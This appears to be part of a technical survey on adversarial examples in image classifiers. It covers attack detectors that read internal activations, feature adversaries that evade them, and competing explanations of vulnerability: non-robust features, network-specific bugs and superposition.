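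## Whether the change outside the logits gives attacks away

Bai and colleagues found that attacks change the non-logit outputs of an invertible network, and suggested that patterns in those outputs might help defend against attacks. They didn't build a detector, but other researchers have built many that use the internal activations of ordinary classifiers. When the attacker doesn't know about the detector, the best of these catch most attacked images but also raise some false alarms.

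Most detectors based on a classifier's internal activations use information from both the logits and the rest of the change, and the logits of attacked images are often unusual too. The success of these detectors therefore doesn't prove that the change outside the logits gives attacks away. An attacker with a different objective can also make a whole layer's activations resemble those of a natural image.

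### Why the two parts might not match

The usual attacks optimize the logits without constraining the rest of the representation, but in natural images the two tend to vary together. Suppose a network has one logit, $a$, and one non-logit feature, $b$. Cats have values near $a = 1$ and $b = 1$, and dogs have values near $a = -1$ and $b = -1$. An attack on a cat moves $a$ to −1 and happens to leave $b$ at 0.6. The value of $a$ is normal for a dog and the value of $b$ is normal for a cat, but no natural image has both. A detector trained on the combinations that occur in natural images could flag this one.

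The change outside the logits can reveal an attack only if it doesn't point to the same wrong class as the logits. The results of Su and colleagues suggest that it may point to that class in the last feature layer, but less so in the early layers. A mismatch between layers may therefore be easier to detect than one within the last layer.

### Earlier detectors

Two detectors from 2018 still serve as standard comparisons, for example in *A Unified Detection Framework for AI-Related Content and Artifacts* (2026). Lee and colleagues' detector uses the Mahalanobis distance, which measures how far an image's features lie from a class mean relative to the usual spread in that direction. Ma and colleagues' detector estimates local intrinsic dimensionality, which is how quickly the number of neighboring images grows with distance from an image. In a $d$-dimensional space, doubling the distance multiplies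 the number of neighbors by about $2^d$. Attacked images tend to have unusual values on both measures.

Later detectors look more at relations between layers. In *NeuroTrace*, Eshete (2026) represents the flow of activations through a network as a graph, and argues that signals from single layers, such as logits, don't capture how information passes between layers. Detectors that use internal activations each depend on the particular network they read, a practical drawback that *GraphRectify* (2026) tries to reduce.

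### Large shifts at a few layers

*A Few Large Shifts* assumes that an attack's effect grows sharply at a few steps between layers. To test this, the researchers measured the squared change per activation in each layer and calculated how much it grew from one layer to the next. They set the limit for each step at three standard deviations above its mean growth under harmless transformations. Across the 12 combinations of dataset and network mentioned earlier, 87.5% of attacked images exceeded the limit at one or more steps, compared with 3.6% of images altered by cropping, flipping or random noise. On average, the largest step accounted for 70% of the total growth under attack.

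The comparison is somewhat biased toward the hypothesis because cropping or flipping an image changes many pixel values greatly, so that change can grow less in later layers than an attack's tiny perturbation can. The largest growth also occurred most often at the step from the last features to the logits in all four CIFAR-10 networks, but elsewhere in the CIFAR-100 and ImageNet networks.

These measurements require the clean version of each image, which a deployed detector doesn't have. The method therefore uses two tests that need only the image being checked.

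### The reconstruction test

The reconstruction test checks whether the intermediate layers fit the last feature layer. For each of $K$ intermediate layers, a small network $R_k$ learns from clean images to reconstruct that layer's activations $h_k$ from the last features $h_L$. On a new image, its error is

$$e_k = \|h_k(x) - R_k(h_L(x))\|_2^2$$

If the last features resemble a truck's while an earlier layer still resembles a dog's, the reconstruction should be poor. The score combines the average error with a measure of how unevenly the errors fall across the layers:

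$$\mathrm{RT}(x) = \big(\log K - H(q)\big)\,\log\Big(\frac{1}{K}\sum_k e_k\Big)$$

Here $q$ is the softmax of the errors and $H$ is entropy, which is highest when the errors are equal. With three layers, errors of 2, 2 and 2 give a score of zero. Errors of 1, 1 and 4 have the same average but give a score of 0.51, because most of the error is in one layer.

### The logit-layer test

The logit-layer test compares how much the prediction and the features move when the image changes slightly. It uses a few learned image transformations, $T_1$ to $T_G$. Training on clean images adjusts them so that they change the intermediate features as much as possible while changing the prediction as little as possible. The score is

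$$\mathrm{LT}(x) = \frac{1}{G}\sum_{g=1}^{G}\log\frac{H(p(x))\,\|o - p(T_g x)\|_2^2 + c}{D_g(x) + c}$$

where $p$ contains the softmax probabilities, $o$ has a 1 for the predicted class and 0 elsewhere, $D_g$ is the average squared change in the features, and $c$ is a small constant. The score is high when the prediction moves a lot relative to the features.

Part of this score measures only the network's confidence. If a two-class network gives probabilities of 0.6 and 0.4, the squared distance in the numerator is 0.32 even when the transformation changes nothing. The entropy $H(p(x))$ also depends only on the logits.

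The combined detector converts both scores to a common scale based on clean images, then adds their squares, so it flags unusually low scores as well as unusually high ones. Neither test needs attacked images for training, and a separate set of clean images determines the alarm threshold.

### Detection rates

The main tests used a ResNet-110 on CIFAR-10 and a DenseNet-121 on ImageNet. The max-norm budget was 0.05 (about 13/255) for FGSM, 0.02 (about 5/255) for PGD and 8/255 for the other attacks. AutoAttack is a standard set of four attacks, including Square.

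The table gives the area under the ROC curve (AUC), the probability that a random attacked image scores higher than a random clean one. Guessing would give 50%.

| Attack | CIFAR-10, reconstruction | CIFAR-10, logit-layer | ImageNet, reconstruction | ImageNet, logit-layer | ImageNet, combined |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 99.93% | 97.50% | 94.31% | 96.18% | 97.60% |
| PGD | 96.89% | 98.61% | 99.99% | 97.89% | 99.99% |
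| Carlini-Wagner | 99.99% | 97.08% | 92.18% | 94.06% | 91.19% |
| AutoAttack | 99.99% | 99.60% | not tested | not tested | not tested |
| Square | 85.38% | 97.47% | not tested | not tested | not tested |

The local-dimensionality detector did much worse on CIFAR-10, with an AUC of 68% for PGD. On ImageNet it reached 98% for PGD when its training included PGD examples, but only 53% when it didn't. Training without attacked images is therefore an advantage of the newer method.

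In practice, one has to choose a threshold. The next table gives the share of attacked CIFAR-10 images that the combined detector flagged when all attacks had a budget of 8/255.

| Attack | Accuracy without detector | Flagged at 5% false alarms | Flagged at 10% false alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 25.75% | 84.84% | 94.13% |
| PGD | 0.00% | 99.27% | 99.68% |
| Carlini-Wagner | 47.17% | 90.46% | 96.48% |
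| AutoAttack | 0.00% | 88.86% | 89.90% |

The results for AutoAttack are inconsistent. Even at a 50% false-alarm rate, the detector flagged only 93.87% of AutoAttack images, so its AUC can be at most about 97%. The combined detector's reported AUC of 99.99% must therefore come from a different test.

A false-alarm rate of 5% is also high if attacks are rare. With one attack per 1,000 images, a detector that catches 99% of attacks would raise about 50 false alarms for every attack it caught.

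The detector also flags degraded images that no one has attacked. With a threshold set for 5% false alarms on ordinary clean images, it flagged 79% of heavily pixelated images and 35% of images with strong Gaussian noise. Setting a new threshold for each kind of image brought the false alarm rate back to about 5%. An unusual internal pattern can therefore result from poor image quality rather than an attack.

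### Attackers who know about the detector

Detectors have often failed once attackers took them into account. *A Few Large Shifts* evaluates a defense on CIFAR-10, counting it as successful if the classifier is still correct or the detector raises an alarm. The defense succeeded on 99.27% of images against PGD that ignored the detector. Against attacks that took the detector into account, at a budget of 8/255 and with 5% false alarms, it succeeded on 33.7% of images for one attack and 21% to 23% for a stronger one.

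Combining the detector with an adversarially trained classifier raised the success rate against the stronger attack to about 93%. Much of that may be due to the classifier. In a separate test of three adversarially trained classifiers, the most robust one resisted 55.9% of attacks on its own and 83.1% with the detector.

Some evidence suggests that fooling the classifier conflicts with passing the reconstruction test. For 99.8% of 1,000 successful PGD examples, a small change that made the classification more wrong also tended to raise the reconstruction score. This conflict makes evasion harder but doesn't prevent it, since attacks still succeed at low rates.

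### A trace in the logits themselves

*Learning to Verify* (2026) points out that simple scores based on the logits, such as the highest softmax probability, can miss attacks that make the classifier confidently wrong. But the full set of logits can contain much more information than these scores. *Defending Adversarial Attacks by Correcting logits* (Li, Xie and colleagues, 2019) ran PGD on all 50,000 ImageNet validation images and found that it usually raised the average of an image's 1,000 logits.

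Neither softmax nor the cross-entropy loss that PGD optimizes depends on this average, so the argument about unconstrained changes also applies within the logits. An attack can leave a trace in the average without affecting its objective or the classifier's decision.

Li and colleagues then trained a two-layer network to recover the correct class from the logits alone, using both clean and attacked examples. It raised a ResNet-50's accuracy under PGD from 0.00% to 72.39%, close to the model's original 76.13% on clean images. The correction lowered accuracy on clean images slightly, to 73.85%.

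Some of the recovered information probably came from the attack rather than the image. For a DenseNet-121, accuracy was 88.29% after attack and correction, compared with 74.47% on clean images. PGD uses the correct label to decide which logit to push down, so the attacked logits can reveal that label even when the classifier would have been wrong about the clean image. The correction network also relied heavily on a few fixed classes, such as "manhole cover", whatever the image showed.

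The change outside the logits differs between attacks. On 1,000 images that the ResNet-50 had classified correctly, a correction network trained on Carlini-Wagner examples recovered 66.8% of Carlini-Wagner examples, but one trained on PGD examples recovered only 10.3% of them. None of these attacks was adapted to the correction network.

These results make it harder to interpret a detector that uses internal activations. Let $A$ indicate whether an image has been attacked. Since the last features $h$ determine the logits $z$, the chain rule for mutual information gives

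$$I(A;h) = I(A;z) + I(A;h \mid z)$$

A successful detector based on $h$ shows that the left-hand side is positive. Li and colleagues' results show that the logits alone can account for some of it. Bai and colleagues' suggestion holds only if the last term is positive, meaning that the features contain information about the attack that the logits don't.

One could test whether the change outside the logits helps reveal attacks by training the best possible detector on the logits and seeing whether adding the null-space component of the features improves it. *A Few Large Shifts* doesn't report this comparison, but it does report the AUC of its logit-layer score with parts removed. For AutoAttack, the AUC fell from 99.60% to 57.14% without the entropy term and to 50.01%, no better than guessing, without the change in the features. For PGD, it fell from 98.61% to 59.37% and 65.49%, respectively.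 The score therefore needed both terms to detect these attacks well. For Carlini-Wagner, removing the change in the features raised the AUC from 97.08% to 99.29%.

This is evidence that the features help detect attacks beyond what the logits provide, but it is modest because the score without the feature term isn't the best detector one could build from the logits, and the change in the features includes directions that affect the logits.

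### Feature adversaries

The main objection to relying on the non-logit part is that an attacker doesn't have to leave it unconstrained. Sabour, Cao and colleagues (2016), in *Adversarial Manipulation of Deep Representations*, made small changes to an image so that its activations in a chosen layer would match those of an unrelated natural image, the guide. For a source image $x_s$, a guide $x_g$ and layer $k$, they solved

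$$\min_{x'} \|h_k(x') - h_k(x_g)\|_2^2 \quad \text{subject to} \quad \|x' - x_s\|_\infty \le \delta$$

The value of $\delta$ was usually 10 on a 0 to 255 scale, which left little or no visible distortion. The resulting images are called feature adversaries.

Most of the experiments used the last feature layer of CaffeNet, a network similar to AlexNet. That layer has 4,096 features and the network has 1,000 logits, so the null space of the final weight matrix has at least 3,096 dimensions. At a budget of 10, the attack reduced the average distance to the guide's features to 12% of the original distance between source and guide. For 100 random pairs of images, the network predicted the guide's class in 95 cases and the source's class in none.

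Matching all the features also brings the null-space part close to the guide's, so the logits and the non-logit part are about as consistent with each other as they are in a natural image. Sabour and colleagues tested whether the features looked natural by fitting a simple statistical model to the guide's neighbors, and found that the feature adversaries fit in well among them. In 71% of the pairs tested, the adversary and its guide also had the same three nearest neighbors.

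Images from an earlier attack that optimized only the class label didn't fit the corresponding model well. This supports the argument for detecting ordinary attacks, but it also shows that the abnormality is a by-product of their objective; an attack can change the network's answer without producing it.

Feature adversaries don't work equally well on all images. Sabour and colleagues had trouble with handwritten characters and low-resolution images, and sometimes had to allow changes so large that traces of the guide became visible. *Deep k-Nearest Neighbors* (2018) tested feature adversaries against a method that compares an image with its nearest training examples at every layer. The attacks succeeded on 19.6% of handwritten digits at a budget of 0.3 and on 70.0% of house-number photographs at 0.1. However, the successful attacks changed some of what the images showed. Both budgets are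 much larger than the 0.04 that was usually enough for Sabour and colleagues' photographs.

Matching one layer doesn't make every layer look natural. When Sabour and colleagues matched the last feature layer, the early layers still resembled the source image more than the guide. In a fully invertible network, the complete output can't match the guide's exactly unless the two images are identical, but the remaining difference can still look natural. The reconstruction test in *A Few Large Shifts* checks for mismatches between layers, so it might catch a feature adversary that matches only the last one, but the paper didn't test this kind of attack.

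## What the findings say about why adversarial examples exist

A change in the non-logit part is compatible with every major explanation of adversarial examples, so its existence alone doesn't favor any of them. The Jacobian argument predicts such a change whenever the logits and the other features depend on the same pixels, regardless of what makes the logits so sensitive. The explanations might be distinguished by the direction of the change, whether it resembles a natural difference between classes, and whether the same perturbation has a similar effect in other networks.

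Experiments on why adversarial examples exist have given mixed results. Ordinary PGD perturbations contain real evidence for the wrong class that a new network can learn from, but attackers can also build perturbations with almost no such evidence. Superposition, in which a layer stores more features than it has dimensions, makes toy networks vulnerable, but nobody has shown that it is the main cause in image classifiers.

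### Non-robust features

Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, argued that classifiers learn any pattern that predicts the class, including patterns that people can't see and that a small perturbation can reverse. They define a feature as any function $f$ from images to numbers, scaled to have mean zero and variance one. With two classes, labeled $y = +1$ and $y = -1$, a feature is useful if it correlates with the label:

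$$\mathbb{E}[\,y \cdot f(x)\,] \ge \rho > 0$$

It is robustly useful if the correlation survives the worst perturbation within the budget:

$$\mathbb{E}\Big[\inf_{\delta}\; y \cdot f(x + \delta)\Big] \ge \gamma > 0$$

A non-robust feature is useful but not robustly useful. For example, if $y \cdot f(x)$ averages 0.8 and an attacker can lower it by 3 on any image, the feature helps on clean images but, on average, favors the wrong label on attacked ones.

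The main experiment in "Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features" trained a new network on attacked images with wrong labels. Each CIFAR-10 training image was perturbed, within an $L_2$ budget of 0.5, so that an existing network assigned it to the next class on the list, and was then labeled with that class. A picture of a cat, for example, was slightly altered and labeled "deer". A network that learned only from the visible content would call real cats deer. Instead, the new network classified 43.7% of clean test images correctly, compared with 10% for guessing. It must have learned from the perturbations, because nothing else in the training set linked the label "deer" to real pictures of deer.

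In another version of the experiment, the wrong labels were random, so the visible content was uninformative rather than misleading. Goh (2019), in *Robust Feature Leakage*, calculated that faint robust features in the perturbations could account for at least 23.5 percentage points of the 88% accuracy in this version. Such leakage is a less likely explanation when the labels follow a fixed rule, because most of the robust features then point to the wrong answer.

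Ilyas and colleagues also tried to remove non-robust features from the training data. They started from randomly chosen images and adjusted each one until its last-layer features in an adversarially trained network matched those of a training image. Ordinary training on the resulting images produced a network with some resistance to attacks. Crawford, Khanna and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal*, repeated this and found only slight resistance at the usual budget of 8/255, where the network classified 2.0% of attacked images correctly, compared with 61.6% for adversarial training. They also found that the supposedly robust images still contained non-robust features.

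Under the feature account, a perturbation adds real evidence for the target class, so it should move the representation toward the values that natural images of that class produce, including in directions that don't affect the logits. It should move the representation only part of the way, because the image's robust features still belong to the original class.

### Attacks that teach a new network nothing

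Nakkiran (2019), in *Adversarial Examples are Just Bugs, Too*, built attacks that fool one network without carrying usable evidence for the target class. His attack lowers the target network's loss for the wrong class $t$ while keeping ten other networks, $f_1$ to $f_{10}$, correct:

$$J(f, x', t) + \frac{1}{10}\sum_{i=1}^{10} J(f_i, x', y)$$

All the networks were ResNet-18s trained on CIFAR-10 from different random starting weights. A perturbation that added real features of the target class would tend to fool the other ten networks too, so the second term discourages it.

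The table compares this attack with ordinary PGD. The last two columns describe a new network trained on the attacked images with wrong labels. On clean images, this network predicts the correct class if it learned from the perturbations, and the next class on the list if it learned from the visible content.

| Attack | Budget | Fools its target | Fools a new network | Follows perturbations | Follows visible content |
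|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PGD | $L_\infty$, 8/255 | 99.6% | 52.1% | 23.7% | 40.4% |
| Nakkiran's attack | $L_\infty$, 8/255 | 98.6% | 0.8% | 2.5% | 75.9% |
| PGD | $L_2$, 2.5 | 99.9% | 82.5% | 33.2% | 27.3% |
| Nakkiran's attack | $L_2$, 2.5 | 99.3% | 1.7% | 2.8% | 70.8% |

The new attack worked almost as well as PGD against the network it targeted, but it rarely transferred to other networks, and networks trained on its images learned the visible content. Even with PGD at 8/255, the visible content had more influence than the perturbations. PGD perturbations contain class evidence, but how strongly a new network relies on it depends on the attack and the perturbation budget.

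Nakkiran also constructed a dataset with no non-robust features in any ordinary sense. Every image is all black or all white, with slight noise in each pixel, and 10% of the labels are wrong. On a scale from −1 for black to +1 for white, a simple linear classifier can withstand changes of up to 0.9 to every pixel. But when a ResNet-18 was trained on 10,000 of these images until it fit 99.9% of the labels, a perturbation of 0.01 changed its answer on almost every test image. The same network had been robust after one pass through the training data. To fit the wrong labels, it had to treat nearly identical images differently, which made it extremely sensitive to noise.

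In a reply published with Nakkiran's comment, Ilyas and his coauthors agreed that such attacks exist and said they had never claimed that all attacks use real features. They argued that fixing a network's bugs won't remove the attacks that do use real features. So the two sides disagree less than their titles suggest.

They disagree more about the definition of a non-robust feature. Nakkiran considers the definition empty because every robust feature has a non-robust counterpart that agrees with it on all natural images. Suppose $x_1$ is $+1$ for one class and $-1$ for the other, and $x_2$ is zero in every natural image. The function $x_1 + 100x_2$ predicts the class perfectly, but changing $x_2$ by 0.02 can reverse its sign. The function meets the definition even though $x_2$ contains no information about the class.

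Ilyas and colleagues acknowledge that their definition allows such combinations, but argue that their training experiment rules them out. A network that learned to predict the class from $x_2$ would fail on natural images, where $x_2$ is always zero. The experiment therefore tests for real class evidence better than the formal definition does.

If an attack exploits a bug like $x_2$, there is no reason to expect the non-logit part to move toward the target class. Other features that depend on $x_2$ will also change, in ways determined by the network's weights, and the same perturbation may barely affect a different network.

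### Which kind attackers usually find

Crawford and colleagues tried to measure how often PGD uses each kind of weakness. For each attacked network, they trained four others in the same way from different starting weights and averaged their predictions, which gives $\tilde f$. They then compared $\tilde f$ on the clean and the attacked image:

$$JS_\Delta = \frac{JS\big(\tilde f(x),\, \tilde f(x')\big)}{\text{average } JS \text{ between clean images of classes } y \text{ and } t}$$

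The Jensen–Shannon distance, $JS$, measures how far apart two sets of probabilities are. If $JS_\Delta$ is near 1, the other networks respond as if the attack had replaced the image with one from the target class. If it is near zero, they hardly respond, and Crawford and colleagues call such an attack a bug.

On a ResNet-50 trained on CIFAR-10, a sizable share of the successful attacks at small budgets were bugs, while most of those at larger budgets used features. Adversarially trained networks resisted the bugs at small budgets. Attackers needed a budget of about 32/255 to substantially manipulate these networks' predictive features.

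The two kinds also reacted differently to harmless changes. Crawford and colleagues applied the random flips, crops, rotations and color changes that the network had seen in training. After these changes, ordinary PGD images at a budget of 16/255 kept the target label 95.1% of the time. Images from an attack like Nakkiran's kept it only 3.9% of the time, and 85.7% of them returned to their original class. A bug therefore seems to depend on a precise arrangement of pixels.

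The experiments tested only PGD, but the pattern may also matter for Carlini-Wagner, which minimizes the size of its perturbation. If bugs need smaller perturbations than features do, Carlini-Wagner may find more bugs than PGD does. Its effect on the non-logit part may then differ from PGD's in kind as well as in size.

An important limitation of the metric is that it counts transfer as evidence that an attack uses features of the data. Networks trained on the same data may share weaknesses for other reasons, such as similar patterns of superposition, and the metric would wrongly count an attack on such a weakness as one that uses features. Crawford and colleagues also expect real attacks to lie on a continuum between the two kinds.

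### Small patterns within larger ones

Non-robust features could be small pieces of patterns that people recognize, such as the texture of a dog's nose, rather than invisible quirks of a dataset. *Adversarial Perturbations Are Not So Weird* (Springer, Mitchell and Kenyon, 2021) describes such features as entangled with robust ones and tests whether networks learn them.

They trained networks on attacked images with wrong labels, as Ilyas and colleagues had, so that only non-robust features were useful. They then tested the networks on images designed so that only robust features were useful. If the two kinds of feature responded to unrelated patterns, the networks should have done no better than guessing.

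| Test images | Guessing | Trained with random wrong labels | Trained with wrong labels by a fixed rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, clean | 10% | 46.8% | 21.9% |
| CIFAR-10, robust features | 10% | 21.4–23.4% | 11.1–14.3% |
| ImageNet-9, clean | 11.1% | 49.2% | 38.3% |
| ImageNet-9, robust features | 11.1% | 24.3–31.4% | 21.8–24.4% |

The ranges cover test sets made with networks of different robustness. ImageNet-9 is a small version of ImageNet with nine animal classes. The last column is the stricter test, because any robust features these networks learned would lower their score. The result is clearly above guessing on ImageNet-9 but only barely above it on CIFAR-10.

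The conclusion also depends on whether the test images lack useful non-robust features. Crawford and colleagues found that images made by this method still contain some, which could explain part of the accuracy without any entanglement. The entanglement is also between patterns in images, and the experiment doesn't show that the same units inside a network respond to both kinds of pattern.

A related experiment by Springer and colleagues gives stronger evidence about transfer. They attacked networks with different amounts of adversarial training and tested the resulting adversarial examples on ordinary networks of other designs. Targeted attacks rarely transferred from an ordinary network, but they transferred much more often from one adversarially trained at a very small $L_2$ budget, about 1/16. Slight adversarial training may remove features peculiar to one network and leave those that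 many networks share.

If non-robust features are pieces of natural patterns, an attack should change the non-logit part in some of the ways a real change of class would, but leave out many others. For example, it might add the texture of a dog's nose without the shape of a dog.

### How overlapping features add up

Superposition places the weakness in the network's way of storing information. Suppose a layer represents features as directions $v_1, v_2, \dots$, each of length 1, and its activations are

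$$h = \sum_i a_i v_i$$

where $a_i$ is the strength of feature $i$. If there are more features than dimensions, the directions can't all be at right angles. Reading feature $j$ from the layer then picks up some of the others:

$$v_j^\top h = a_j + \sum_{i \ne j} a_i\, v_j^\top v_i$$

The sum on the right is called interference. It stays small on natural images as long as only a few features are active at once.

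For example, suppose a 50-dimensional layer stores "cat" and 100 other features, each of which overlaps the cat direction by 0.1. A natural image in which three of the others are fully active raises the cat reading by only 0.3, and the network can learn to ignore anything below 0.5. But an attacker can raise all 100 by just 0.1 each. Each then adds 0.01 to the cat reading, for a total of 1, as much as a real cat would add. Random changes of the same size mostly cancel and move the reading by about 0.1.

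The same perturbation also moves the layer in directions that don't affect the cat logit. If the rest of each feature points in an unrelated direction, these other movements add up to a length of about 1. About half of the squared change then lies outside the one direction that the cat logit uses, compared with about 99% for the random changes.

The most efficient perturbation in $L_2$ distance also raises the cat feature, by ten times as much as each of the others. That accounts for half of the perturbation's squared length. So an attack on superposition can contain real evidence for the target class, and a new network might learn from it. This is why the experiment with wrong labels can't easily distinguish superposition from non-robust features.

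### Superposition in toy networks

*Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition* (Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues, 2026) tests this idea with an artificial task. Each input is a list of numbers divided into blocks, one per class, and the correct class is the one whose block has the largest sum. The network compresses the list linearly into $m$ dimensions and computes $k$ logits from them. Recomputing the block sums after an attack shows whether the correct class has changed.

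If $W_e$ is the matrix that compresses the input and $w_s$ and $w_t$ are the weight vectors of the original and target classes, the most efficient $L_2$ perturbation is

$$\delta \propto W_e^\top (w_t - w_s)$$

The perturbations that PGD found closely matched this direction, with cosines of 0.92 to 0.97. Stevinson and colleagues treat the match as evidence that PGD exploits superposition. But the formula is the gradient of the logit margin, which a successful PGD attack should follow in any linear network. An independent replication in 2026 found the same close match even when the network had a dimension for every class and the attacks failed.

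Varying the amount of superposition and measuring robustness is more informative. The table gives accuracy under attack for different numbers of classes per dimension, at an $L_2$ budget of 0.2.

| Classes per dimension | $m = 2$, original | $m = 2$, replication | $m = 5$, original | $m = 5$, replication |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 98.7% | 100% | 92.0% | 97.3% |
| 2 | 75.8% | 79.5% | 87.2% | 70.5% |
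| 3 | 31.0% | 50.4% | 59.0% | 50.6% |
| 4 | 11.1% | 18.7% | 33.5% | 30.1% |

Both sets of results show a steep decline. The replication used longer training and a stronger attack, which may explain why the exact values differ. With one dimension per class, Stevinson and colleagues found no perturbation in 1,000 attempts that changed the network's answer without changing the correct class. In this setting, superposition is enough to create adversarial examples.

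The toy networks also suggest that attacks transfer because correlations in the input lead different networks to arrange their classes similarly. When the input features were independent, each network arranged its classes differently and only 5% of attacks transferred. When classes tended to occur together in pairs, 33% did. When the correlations placed all the classes in a fixed circular order, networks with different starting weights learned nearly the same arrangement, and 98% of attacks transferred. The replication found the same trend, and also found that features that often occur together can merge into a single direction when dimensions are scarce, rather than staying at right angles.

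### Superposition in image classifiers

Stevinson and colleagues then trained vision transformers on CIFAR-10 and other datasets, with a narrow layer just before the logits. For each attack from class $s$ to class $t$, they computed every other class $c$'s overlap with the attack direction, $r_c = w_c^\top(w_t - w_s)$, and the perturbation's first-order effect on that class's logit, $a_c = (\nabla_x z_c)^\top\delta$. On CIFAR-10, the correlation between $r_c$ and $a_c$ across classes averaged 0.89 with a two-dimensional layer and 0.16 with a ten-dimensional one. ResNet-50 and a third design showed the same trend.

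The overlaps between class directions therefore help predict which other logits an attack will disturb. For a plain gradient step,

$$a_c \propto w_c^\top\, \mathbf{J}\mathbf{J}^\top (w_t - w_s)$$

where $\mathbf{J}$ is the Jacobian from the pixels to the narrow layer. The two lists agree if the network stretches all directions in that layer about equally. In two dimensions, there is little room for them to disagree. With ten dimensions, the ten class directions are nearly evenly spaced, so every other class has almost the same overlap with the attack and there is little left to predict.

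The correlation describes the form of the attacks. It doesn't show that overlap makes them succeed, and the accuracies under attack suggest that it isn't the main cause here:

| Dimensions before the logits | Average overlap of class directions | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under PGD, 2/255 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.61 | 57.6% | 11.5% |
| 3 | 0.43 | 78.2% | 12.9% |
| 5 | 0.23 | 87.5% | 13.4% |
| 10 | 0.12 | 89.1% | 13.8% |

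Stevinson and colleagues use these accuracies to argue that the vulnerability doesn't come from a general loss of capacity. But they show that reducing the overlap fivefold hardly made the network more robust. The network with the least overlap lost the most accuracy, 75 percentage points compared with 46. Superposition in earlier layers could still be responsible, since the experiment changed only the last layer.

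Results on neural collapse also suggest that superposition is not necessary for adversarial vulnerability. When class directions are perfectly evenly spaced, an attack from one class toward another has no overlap with any third class. Yet PGD reduced the accuracy of Su and colleagues' collapsed networks to almost zero. Stevinson and colleagues claim only that superposition is sufficient for vulnerability.

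These experiments also reveal little about the part of a layer's change that doesn't affect the logits. If a layer has no more dimensions than there are classes and $W$ has full rank, the null space of $W$ contains only the zero vector, so every change in the layer changes the logits. The same is generally true of a ResNet-18 trained on ImageNet, which computes 1,000 logits from 512 features. Stevinson and colleagues measured an attack's side effect on other logits. They also trained transformers without a narrow layer and found that stronger weight decay confined most of the variation to fewer dimensions and raised the correlation from 0.14 to 0.79. For these networks, they report the correlation but not the accuracy under attack.

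In an exploratory appendix, Stevinson and colleagues apply sparse autoencoders to a CLIP vision transformer, using 10,000 pairs of clean and attacked images. Replacing one layer's activations with the autoencoder's reconstructions left most attacks intact. Accuracy on the attacked images rose from zero to 1–2% at three earlier layers and to 11% at the last layer tested. The reconstructions therefore retain most of what makes the attacks work. Stevinson and colleagues also compare the number, overlap and strength of active features for clean, attacked and noisy images, but they present these comparisons as preliminary and draw no firm conclusions.

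### Does robustness reduce superposition?

Gorton and Lewis (2025), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*, tested the link between superposition and adversarial vulnerability in both directions. Their toy networks compress 100 features into 20 dimensions and then reconstruct them. When features were rarer in the training data, the networks stored more of them and generally became more vulnerable, although robustness improved temporarily when features paired up in opposite directions. Adversarial training made the networks more robust, and they stored fewer features per dimension. Some were more robust than their amount of superposition would predict, so the arrangement of the features probably matters as well as their number.

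In real networks, Gorton and Lewis could test only whether adversarial training affects superposition, because no method exists for changing superposition directly. They trained sparse autoencoders on ResNet-18s adversarially trained on ImageNet at $L_2$ budgets of 0, 1, 3 and 5. For a fixed number of active features, the autoencoders reconstructed the more robust networks' activations more accurately. Gorton and Lewis infer that these networks have less superposition, and write that they have no other hypothesis for the result.

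Alternatively, adversarial training may make activations vary along fewer directions, which would make them easier to reconstruct even if the remaining features overlapped just as much. The description of the networks is also puzzling because it gives their four stages 256 to 2,048 dimensions, which fits a ResNet-50, whereas the last stage of a ResNet-18 has 512.

Attacked images activated about 1.1 times as many features as clean images after the first layer, and two to four times as many after the third block, depending on the attack. This fits the idea that attacks switch on many interfering features. But an autoencoder trained on clean images might respond this way to any unusual input, and the comparison doesn't include random noise of the same size.

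### What could tell the explanations apart

The table lists what each account seems to predict about the non-logit part. These predictions are inferences, since none of these works tested them.

| Explanation | Direction of the change | Overlap with natural class differences | Effect in other networks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Non-robust features | Toward the target class | Substantial but incomplete | Similar |
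| Bugs | Particular to the network | About as low as for noise | Little |
| Superposition | Many small feature changes, determined by their overlaps | Partial | Similar if the features overlap in the same way |

Excessive invariance, a classifier's tendency to ignore changes in what an image shows, explains why the logits can stay the same when the image's content changes. It doesn't explain why a tiny perturbation can change the logits, so it doesn't compete with these accounts.

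Researchers have measured the direction of the change best in the last feature layer. Su and colleagues found that attacks moved training images from one class mean toward another. The feature account predicts this, but the finding doesn't rule out the other accounts, because the logits in a collapsed network depend on exactly the directions that separate the class means, so any successful attack has to move the features along them. Sabour and colleagues found that an attack that optimized only the class label left the features looking unnatural for the new class, which suggests that they only partly resemble that class's usual features.

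Nobody appears to have measured how closely the non-logit change resembles a natural class difference. One could split off the null-space component of both and compute the cosine between them:

$$\cos\Big((I - W^{+}W)\,\Delta,\; (I - W^{+}W)(\mu_t - \mu_y)\Big)$$

Here $\Delta$ is the change in the features under attack, and $\mu_y$ and $\mu_t$ are the class means. Under full neural collapse, the second vector is zero, so one would have to compute the class means from test images or use a network that hasn't collapsed. For the result to be informative, one would compare PGD with Nakkiran's attack at the same budget and with similar changes in the logits. A clearly higher cosine for PGD would support the distinction between features and bugs inside the network as well as in its outputs.

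Transfer between networks is well measured for predicted classes, but not for the non-logit part. In the closest result, Springer and colleagues adjusted images until all their last-layer features in one ordinary network, including any null-space part, approximately matched those of a test image. A second ordinary network assigned the adjusted images to the test image's class 58.3% of the time. Because the logits in the first network matched too, this result doesn't show whether the non-logit part contributed to the transfer.

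Separating superposition from non-robust features is harder, since both allow attacks to transfer between networks and a new network to learn from adversarial examples. A sparse autoencoder might help, because the two accounts differ on which dictionary features an attack should activate most. If the attack adds non-robust features, which are real evidence for the target class, the most active dictionary features should be common in natural images of that class. If it exploits superposition, they should include features that are rare in that class but whose directions overlap with the ones the network uses to recognize it.
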